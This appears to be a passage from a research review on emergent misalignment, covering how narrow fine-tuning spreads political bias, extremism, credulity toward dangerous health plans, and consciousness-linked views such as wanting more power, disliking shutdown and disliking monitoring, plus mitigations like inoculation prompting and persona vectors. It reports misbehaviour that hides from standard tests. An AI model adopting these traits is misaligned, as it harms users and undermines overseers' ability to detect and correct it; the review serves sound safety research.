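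To measure the effects, an AI judge placed each answer to a new question on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The study defines the shift on each question as:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

*Breadth* is the range of subjects in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. The researchers chose ten subjects where political differences are common, such as criminal justice, medicine and the environment, and eight everyday ones, such as food and holidays.

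*Amplification* compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

The average shifts across subjects were:

| Training answers | Number of examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
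| Market-oriented business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Progressive business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |
| Texts from right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Texts from left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The economics models shifted most on political subjects, but the effect extended to everyday ones. As a negative control, the team asked questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The scores barely moved, so the judge was not simply reacting to any change in the model's writing. Three other judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave almost identical results to the main judge, GPT-4.1, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

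The business and workplace results matter most in practice, because companies fine-tune models on this kind of material. The results from think-tank texts show that the effect does not depend on AI-written examples. But they are weaker evidence that the effect spreads to unrelated topics, because the texts were openly political and some of the left-leaning ones covered subjects that were also in the test.

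Musical taste had a similar effect. One pair of models learned from 100 short answers that favoured either country music or genres such as hip-hop and indie. The country model shifted right on unrelated subjects and the other shifted left, although none of the examples mentioned politics. The models must have relied on associations from pretraining, since nothing about country music implies a view on taxes or policing. When six other AI models labelled the music answers and test options as left or right, they agreed with the researchers 92% of the time. This shows that the association is common in AI training data, but not that people's musical tastes predict their politics.

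### Prompting with the same examples

For the few-shot comparison, the team gave the original model five training examples in its prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, this produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. The shift was −0.21 with right-leaning examples, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning, and +0.17 with left-leaning examples, compared with +0.24.

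On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted answers by +0.13 to +0.19, not far below the +0.17 to +0.25 from fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples had almost no effect, with shifts between −0.08 and +0.07, although fine-tuning on right-leaning data moved the model clearly to the right. Graham and colleagues describe few-shot prompting as an easy way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. It predicted the direction correctly for the left-leaning economics data but not for the right-leaning data.

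One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five examples may be too few to overcome this lean. The fine-tuned model was also trained on 200 examples, while the prompted one was given only five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

The preview also failed for insecure code and would have led a developer to miss the problem. With examples of such code in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 94 out of 100 for alignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, compared with 88 for a fine-tuned model.

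### How large the political shift is

The effect was much smaller on Gemma-3 12B, where the shifts were −0.039 and +0.087. It also looked small when the team compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The table also includes the balanced economics model, a better comparison than the original model because it learned from the same questions and a similar writing style.

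| Measure | Original | Balanced | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, average score (0 right, 1 left) | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.668 |
| OpinionsQA, similarity to Democrats minus similarity to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.034 | +0.008 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (−10 left, +10 right) | −8.38 | −3.50 | −4.00 | −10.00 |

The balanced data moved the model further right than the right-leaning data did on Gemma-3 and on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics answers have right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. A dry academic style may also pull a left-leaning model towards the middle of the scale. Strictly scientific answers about food safety moved Gemma-3 by −0.032, almost as much as the right-leaning economics answers did.

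The left-leaning and right-leaning models differ by 0.354 on GPT-4.1 and 0.126 on Gemma-3. Style can't explain this difference, because their training answers differed only in the stance taken. It is therefore well established that a stance on economics can spread to other subjects, but much less certain how much of the rightward shift comes from right-leaning content.

The OpinionsQA figures are hard to compare with the judge's scores. Democrats and Republicans agree on many survey questions, so even a strongly partisan model would be only modestly more similar to one party than the other. The right-leaning model also became more similar to Republicans without becoming less similar to Democrats. The shifts varied by subject. On a survey about guns, the left-leaning model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03, but there was almost no difference on questions about automation and trust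 in science.

Adding an equal number of ordinary assistant answers to the economics data reduced the effect but did not reliably remove it. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned significantly further left than the original in all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted in only two.

### Extreme answers and the role of tone

The average shifts don't show how extreme some answers were. Among other things, the fine-tuned models defended racial pseudoscience, supported conspiracy theories and justified political violence. To measure how extreme the answers were, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing views, many of them leading questions. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

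| Training answers | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Supplement marketing | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Much of the increase in extremity seems to come from a general loss of caution, with political outlook adding to it in some models, most clearly the one trained on country music. The right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on left-wing prompts than on right-wing ones, although it should have become more extreme mainly on the right-wing prompts if only an outlook had spread. Training on balanced economics or vitamin advertisements also raised both scores.

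The food-safety data separate tone from content. One set of answers was accurate and scientific in tone, another was accurate but written like a wellness magazine, and a third was pseudoscience in a similar style. The team gave each model 40 prompts in which a user described a dangerous delusion or plan, such as stopping insulin. On a scale where 1 means the model fully pushed back, the original model scored 0.74 and the one trained on the scientific answers scored 0.82. The model trained on accurate wellness-style answers scored 0.58, and the one trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10.

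The wellness-style answers included no false claims, but the model trained on them was less likely to challenge people who believed such claims. Checking the training data for accuracy would not have revealed this.

The study's broader credulity scores are less reliable because the negative control, which had stayed flat for politics, moved by −0.27 for the scientific model and +0.27 for the wellness-style one. The judge seems to have treated the style of an answer about jigsaw puzzles as a sign of scientific or unscientific thinking. The tests with dangerous delusions are better evidence because they have a clearer right answer.

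### Training a model to claim consciousness

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of harmless data in *The Consciousness Cluster*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. They then tested the model for 20 preferences and opinions, many of which an AI that considers itself conscious might have.

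Graham and colleagues report these results from the study and add their own few-shot test, which put ten of the training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt. They also repeated a test from the study in which the model received only an instruction to pretend to be conscious. The table shows how often the model expressed each view.

| View | Fine-tuned | Few-shot | Told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deserves moral consideration | 63% | 90% | 100% |
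| It dislikes having its persona changed | 54% | 28% | 97% |
| It wants more power | 51% | 87% | 100% |
| It dislikes being shut down | 25% | 12% | 97% |
| It is sad when a conversation ends | 24% | 2% | 77% |
| It dislikes having its written reasoning monitored | 2% | 8% | 70% |
| Average of all 20 | 31.5% | 27.4% | 82.3% |

Without the original model's rates, these figures do not show how much each view changed. For example, the fine-tuned model expressed care for humans 94% of the time, but it probably would have done so without fine-tuning. A dislike of being shut down is more likely to have come from the consciousness claims, because the two are obviously related.

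Graham and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned and few-shot averages are close, but the individual rates differ by 14 percentage points on average, so few-shot prompting predicted particular views poorly. Telling the model to pretend produced a much more stereotyped character that resented humans and objected to almost everything, while fine-tuning on the same basic claim had a more selective effect.

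### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why narrow data have such broad effects. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training | The model should become more like its base model, and models without safety training should have little to lose |
| Features overlap inside the network | Behaviour should spread between things the network represents in similar ways, even if people see no connection |
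| The model infers a persona behind the examples | The apparent character and intent of the speaker should matter more than the topic |
| The broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one | Ordinary training should usually find the broad solution, and keeping the change narrow should take extra pressure |

#### Loss of safety training

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training a model on insecure code weakens the earlier training that had suppressed an existing tendency, rather than creating a new one. In one example, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the version trained on insecure code assigned similar probabilities to a harmful sentence, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower probability.

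Giordani also compared the training signals from the insecure code and the educational version and found that they often pointed in opposite directions. This may partly reflect the method, because Giordani subtracted an average from the signals before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, any consistent difference between them would look like opposition. The result still suggests that the model distinguishes between the two requests, which fits an explanation based on intent at least as well.

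Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the explanation that models lose their safety training. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website, and even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted ones caused more. Across questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores also correlated modestly with those of the base models (about 0.3), although in most cases the two sets of scores still differed significantly.

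Several results contradict the idea that losing safety training is the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and further training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. Betley and colleagues' base model became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. GPT-4o trained on insecure code still usually refused harmful requests, which it should not have done if it had simply lost its safety training.

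Recovery can also be fast. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice for 35 steps, and its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.5%. Such a small number of examples could hardly recreate the effects of extensive safety training, so most of those effects had probably survived.

#### Overlapping features

A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, argue that strengthening one feature therefore strengthens its neighbours. If training moves the activations a distance a along one direction, the movement along another is:

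side effect = a × cos(angle between the two directions)

For example, if the directions for "insecure code" and a neighbouring feature such as "harm" have a cosine similarity of 0.2, shifting the model by 10 towards "insecure code" also shifts it by 2 towards "harm".

Graham and colleagues asked their economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" or an equivalent 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-leaning model and 42% for the left-leaning one. A shared political character is an unlikely cause, because conservatives have no obvious reason to prefer turning right or clockwise. An overlap between the political and spatial meanings of "left" and "right" is more plausible.

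Zhang and colleagues provide more general support. They found that the more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. This is a correlation, though, and questions that call for the same character could also have similar activations.

Overlap alone does not easily explain the result of the educational control. The assistant's code was the same in both cases, so any feature that responds only to flawed code should have become stronger in both. To account for the difference, the relevant features must also respond to the user's request, in which case they begin to represent something like the assistant's intent.

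#### An inferred persona

Wang and colleagues searched for the causes of misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler parts called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one a "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

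"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, so their other bad habits appear too. The paper also describes a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Some of the resulting models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A reward provides much less information than a full set of written examples, so the misaligned character was probably already in the model.

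Weakening a model's helpful features may also contribute to misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature that weakened most in misaligned models was associated with the ordinary helpful assistant, and that restoring it lowered misalignment to below 1%. Losing earlier training and adopting a bad persona could therefore be two parts of the same change.

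The persona explanation accounts well for the educational control and for the large effect of the "Assistant" label. It also fits some details of the political experiments. For example, the right-leaning economics model was receptive to racial claims phrased in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, as a certain kind of professor might. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism, but in a poster on the study they suggest that their models adopted specific characters instead of becoming uniformly right-wing.

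But "persona" is partly the researchers' interpretation, and the results fit a mixture of tendencies better than a single malicious persona. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or fiction. Strengthening the toxic feature led to illegal recommendations but not to factual errors, although many of the misaligned models made both. No single feature reproduced the whole pattern of behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

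#### An easier solution

The persona explanation leaves open why training would change a model's general character rather than teach it to be reckless only about money. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) finds that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

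In the two-number model of narrow fine-tuning, the broad solution raises w and b by 4 each, a distance of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, whereas the narrow solution raises only w, by 8. The broad solution changes the model less, so gradual training from the original model tends to reach it first.

This explanation is compatible with the other three because it concerns which solution training finds, not what that solution consists of. It also predicts that different harmful datasets should change a model in similar ways, and several studies support this. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction (cited in *Knowingly Wrong*, 2026). In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains by preventing a fixed set of features from growing during training.

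Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training ever finds a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No run that fitted the training data as well as the others was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues' explanation predicts this result, but the test covered one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule does not directly reward a narrow solution. A stronger test would add a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions, then check how much longer the model takes to learn the risky advice.

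## Predicting and limiting how far a trained behaviour spreads

Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that taught a model to give reckless financial advice without making it misaligned elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried many more training settings on five models. They found that how often a behaviour appears in the training domain usually predicts how often it appears in other domains, and that most settings change both rates together.

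The five models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and the fifth, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. To study unsafe behaviour, the team trained models on harmful advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. To study sycophancy, they trained models to endorse users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, then tested them on both subjects and on finance, security and sport. An AI judge decided whether each answer showed the behaviour. The team varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so the results range from almost no learning to almost complete learning.

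### A straight line between two rates

Percentages are awkward to compare because they bunch up near 0% and 100%. The probit, written Φ⁻¹, spreads them out by converting a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, or bell curve. 84% of values lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so the probit of 84% is 1. The probit of 50% is 0, and that of 16% is −1. Φ converts a position back into a percentage.

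After this conversion, the two rates lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the domain)

The intercept α sets how often the behaviour appears outside the training domain when half the answers within the domain show it. The slope β determines how fast the rate outside the domain rises as the behaviour becomes more common within it.

In an invented example, α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A rate of 50% in the domain has a probit of 0, which gives a probit of −0.5 elsewhere, or a rate of 31%. A rate of 84% has a probit of about 1, which gives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 elsewhere, or a rate of 54%. The last column shows a flatter line with the same intercept.

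| Rate in the domain | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 77% | 55% |

A flatter line therefore reduces the spread only when the behaviour is already common in the training domain.

### How accurate the predictions are

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models for each pair of domains. R², the share of variation the line explains, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in their main comparison, and 0.97 from medical advice to home repairs. The huge range of learning rates partly explains these high values, since any two quantities that both climb from near zero to near their maximum will look closely related.

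A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. In this test, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behaviour and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe behaviour, the line predicted worse than the left-out model's own average. One exception was OLMo, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, so a predicted rate of 31% could easily turn out to be 20% or 40%. The predictions are accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to certify that a model is safe.

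The percentages also depend on how strict the judge is. When the team rescored about 547,000 answers with the stricter criteria from the original research on emergent misalignment, the share judged unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The relationship was still close to a straight line, so the pattern does not come from one judge's standards.

A developer needs results from earlier models to fit the line, and has to train the new model before measuring its rate in the domain. Few-shot prompting can sometimes predict the direction of a change before training, but the line estimates its size.

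### Settings that move a model along the line

The two-number model of narrow fine-tuning also produces a straight line, in log odds instead of probits. (The two scales have a similar shape.) Each training step raises w by c times as much as b, where c is the strength of the signal for the domain. The log odds are b on unrelated inputs and w·c + b inside the domain, so:

rise in log odds elsewhere = rise in log odds in the domain / (1 + c²)

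With c = 1, the slope is 0.5. A higher learning rate or longer training moves the model further along this line without changing c. If real models behave similarly, the shared lines suggest that different models distinguish medicine from home repairs about equally well.

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, limits how complex a change to the weights can be, but a simple change can still have broad effects. For example, a single direction in the activations can make a model cautious about everything. In the largest Qwen model, slopes with LoRA differed from those with full training by at most 0.13.

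Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also changed the slope by at most 0.13. But the total shrinkage is roughly the learning rate times the decay setting times the number of steps, so even the strongest setting would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% in the study's standard run of 128 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a much stronger constraint would help.

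### Training only the later layers

Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues froze most of each model and trained three consecutive layers. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe behaviour, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

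A lower slope does not guarantee a lower rate, so the team also compared runs whose rates in the training domain differed by at most two points. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers led to less unsafe behaviour elsewhere 63% of the time, with a median reduction of only 2 points. When both runs had a rate of at least 50% in the training domain, those figures rose to 94% and 28 points. Most of these runs used one Qwen model, so the size of the benefit is less certain for the other models.

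The reason is unknown. Later layers may receive a clearer signal of the topic, which would correspond to a larger c, but nobody has tested this. Steering by adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations, however, had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not consistently fall with depth.

Models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers the team trained. The printed examples may explain why. In both the legal and the medical examples, users give their name and state a mistaken belief. If the test questions also follow this format, a question about finance may closely resemble the training examples in the way that matters, because the user again wants agreement.

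### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Developers often want to teach a model one trait from examples that also contain another, unwanted trait. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

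The method also worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One of the datasets contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The two-number model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If an instruction raises the trait's probability from 1.8% to 90%, the push on b at each step falls from 0.98 to 0.10.

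In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to prevent it better. This held in four of their five tests, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the base model did not follow the instructions at all before training, so the comparison was uninformative. Small changes in wording can also have effects that are hard to foresee. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

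### Does the benefit come from changing the prompt?

In this kind of training, the instruction is always present, but it is absent from ordinary tests. Whatever a model learns under a fixed prompt can become conditional on that prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, mentions of goblins appeared mostly with the opening of the Nerdy prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection that part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the mismatch between training and test prompts, which can also suppress wanted traits.

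Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective instruction but did not mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse than requests to cheat on programming tests. A mismatch between training and test prompts should alone have helped in all these cases, so the meaning of the instruction also matters.

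These controls do not rule out a smaller contribution from the mismatch. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also learned to use capitals less, although the instruction did not mention them. This did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

More seriously, inoculation may not remove the unwanted trait. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, generally reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

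In the educational control for insecure code, users asked for the flaws. Dubiński and colleagues found that even this training caused significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. The requests had therefore limited where the misalignment appeared without fully preventing it. Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a code template.

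Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, changed the method to address both weaknesses. They set aside 5% of the examples, which showed only the wanted trait, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These examples came with varied ordinary prompts, while the rest kept the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted one than plain inoculation did.

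Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because repeating the same examples with the inoculation prompt on all of them gave worse results on both counts. The model learns from the ordinary prompts what to do when nobody asks for the unwanted trait, much as Whisper learned from the spoken phrases when "thank you for watching" was correct. The clean group has to be selected carefully, since leaving examples of the unwanted trait in it substantially increased the leakage.

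Even with this version, anyone can still elicit the trait by explicitly asking for it. The new method also does not show how much of plain inoculation's benefit came from the mismatch, because the clean examples directly teach the model to leave the trait out under ordinary prompts.

### Adding a persona vector during training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed adding the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then removing it before the model is used. As with inoculation, the model already shows the trait during training, so fine-tuning does less to instil it.

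In the two-number model, this adds a temporary constant to the log odds. With a constant of 4, training has to raise w + b to 0 instead of 4. Once the constant is gone, the trait has a probability of 50% in the domain and 12% elsewhere, instead of 98% and 50%. Both results lie on the same line, so in this simple case the vector makes the model learn less of the trait without making the trait narrower. This is useful if the model can still learn everything else in the examples.

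Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. This table gives the rates after fine-tuning with the strongest steering they tried:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
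| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The method thus left much of the unwanted trait in place, and it also affected refusals. With the hallucination vector, the smaller Qwen model's rate of carrying out harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. The fine-tuning data seem to have weakened refusals, and much of the drop may have come from reversing that. With the sycophancy vector, the same rate rose slightly in Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences like this one may be noise, but a vector meant for one trait can clearly affect others.

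### What the methods cost in learning the intended task

A method that stops all learning would also prevent unwanted behaviour, so a fair comparison of methods has to check whether the model still learns the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues checked this in nine experiments. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French, and a method succeeded if the model learned to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

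They also introduced inoculation adapters, which replace the prompt or vector with an adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. The developer attaches this adapter, keeps it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards it. One advantage is that the model does not need to be able to show the trait on request. In another experiment, every training answer was in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use when asked. An inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to speak some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French.

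| Method | Cost to the intended task |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | The model learns less of the behaviour in the training domain as well |
| Training only later layers | The behaviour can still become common in the domain, but useful skills may also transfer less |
| Inoculation prompting | Often small, though it can weaken wanted traits |
| Inoculation with a clean group | Less of the wanted trait lost, but the developer must identify clean examples |
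| Persona vector during training | Little change in general knowledge, but on average somewhat more of the wanted trait lost than with inoculation prompting |
| Basic inoculation adapter | More of the wanted trait lost than with a prompt or vector, in return for stronger suppression |
| KL penalty on unrelated text | The worst overall trade-off in the nine experiments |

The ranking of the last four single methods is uncertain because results varied greatly between experiments and the averages had wide margins of error. More elaborate adapters preserved more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less, and more prompts could still bring it back.

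The KL penalty did poorly, while a similar penalty succeeded in persona-preserving regularization, because the two studies had different goals. Zhao and colleagues wanted to confine a habit to its training prompt, so a penalty on changes elsewhere suited their purpose. Riché and colleagues wanted French to spread without misalignment, but the penalty discourages both from spreading.

Training only the later layers has a similar limitation. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Training only the later layers again gave flatter lines, even though a developer would want this skill to spread.

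Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompting did little harm to performance in several tests. In one experiment, they trained a base model entirely on programming answers that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, probably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Using the method on data without the unwanted behaviour caused no significant loss on the intended tasks, but in one case it made the model worse at following general instructions.

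## Teaching intended values from a limited set of examples

A company that wants an honest chat model cannot write an example for every question a user might ask, so it trains the model on a limited set and relies on the honesty carrying over to other questions. The same kind of generalisation can make a model trained on insecure code broadly misaligned, or lead a model trained on economics answers to express political opinions on other subjects. Teaching the intended value is difficult because any limited set of examples fits more than one value.

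### One set of refusals, three possible lessons

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to handle risky requests well, but takes every example from medicine. In each one, a user asks how much of a drug to take, and the model politely declines and suggests a doctor. The model could learn to avoid medicine, to be cautious, or to protect the user. It could also learn nothing more than a polite tone. The three lessons agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere:

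| Question | "Avoid medicine" | "Be cautious" | "Protect the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of this heart drug can I take? (training) | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Can I ignore an eviction notice? | Answers freely | Declines | Warns about the deadline and says where to get legal help |
| What does the spleen do? | Declines | Answers | Answers |
| My friend has taken an overdose. What do I do? | Declines | Declines | Says to call an ambulance at once |

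More refusals of the same kind would not change the odds among the three lessons, because each refusal is equally probable under all of them. Which lesson the model learns then depends on how probable each was before these examples and how easy each is to learn.

In a hypothetical case, the starting probabilities are 60% for "avoid medicine", 30% for "be cautious" and 10% for "protect the user". The training data then gains one example in which the model answers the overdose question helpfully. If that answer has a probability of 90% under "protect the user" and 5% under each of the other two, the probability of "protect the user", the intended lesson, rises from 10% to 67%. A second example of the same strength raises it to 97%.

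Stated reasons could work in a similar way. An assistant that wants to protect the user is more likely to explain in its refusal how the drug might interact with the user's other medicines than one that just avoids medicine. If it is twice as likely to do so, five such refusals raise the probability of the intended lesson from 10% to 78%, even though every example is still about drugs. In theory, then, both varied examples and stated reasons help teach the intended lesson. The case for reasons assumes that the model treats them as evidence about the assistant's values, but it might just learn to recite them.

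### Truthfulness on new topics

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether training a model to answer some questions truthfully makes it more truthful on unrelated ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as whether blood type affects personality, that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. For comparison, they trained other copies on false answers or on the same number of ordinary questions from the TriviaQA and MS MARCO datasets.

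The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column shows results on a separate collection of misconceptions, with questions similar to those in TruthfulQA removed.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, AI judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
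| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The controls show that practice at answering questions does not by itself make the model more truthful. The improvement also spread to subjects the model wasn't trained on. When the team left out of training all 283 questions on specialised fields such as health, law and economics, the model still improved on them almost as much as a model trained on every category.

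What the model learned is less clear. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore do well on this test by learning to contradict the question, without learning to answer truthfully. That could explain why the gain on the other misconceptions was only 5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Questions with a surprising but correct "yes" would help to show whether the model had learned to contradict or to be truthful.

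About 160 training questions worked as well as about 650, which suggests that fine-tuning selected a tendency the model already had. To find out where such a tendency might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic equations from invented speakers. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some speakers were usually right about every operation and others were usually wrong. In another, each speaker was right about different operations.

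The networks could reliably extend a speaker's truthfulness to new operations only when the data contained a group of generally truthful speakers. If language models work similarly, they can generalize a value from a few examples when their pretraining data already link different instances of that value. A developer who wants to teach an unusual combination of values may need many more examples.

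### Training a character

Developers of chat models also use character training, which aims to give a model a consistent personality rather than teach it correct answers to particular questions. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malevolent one, and trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on each character.

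Training had two stages. In distillation, a larger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote answers in character, and the small model learned to prefer these to its own. In introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on both. The second stage lets the model fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

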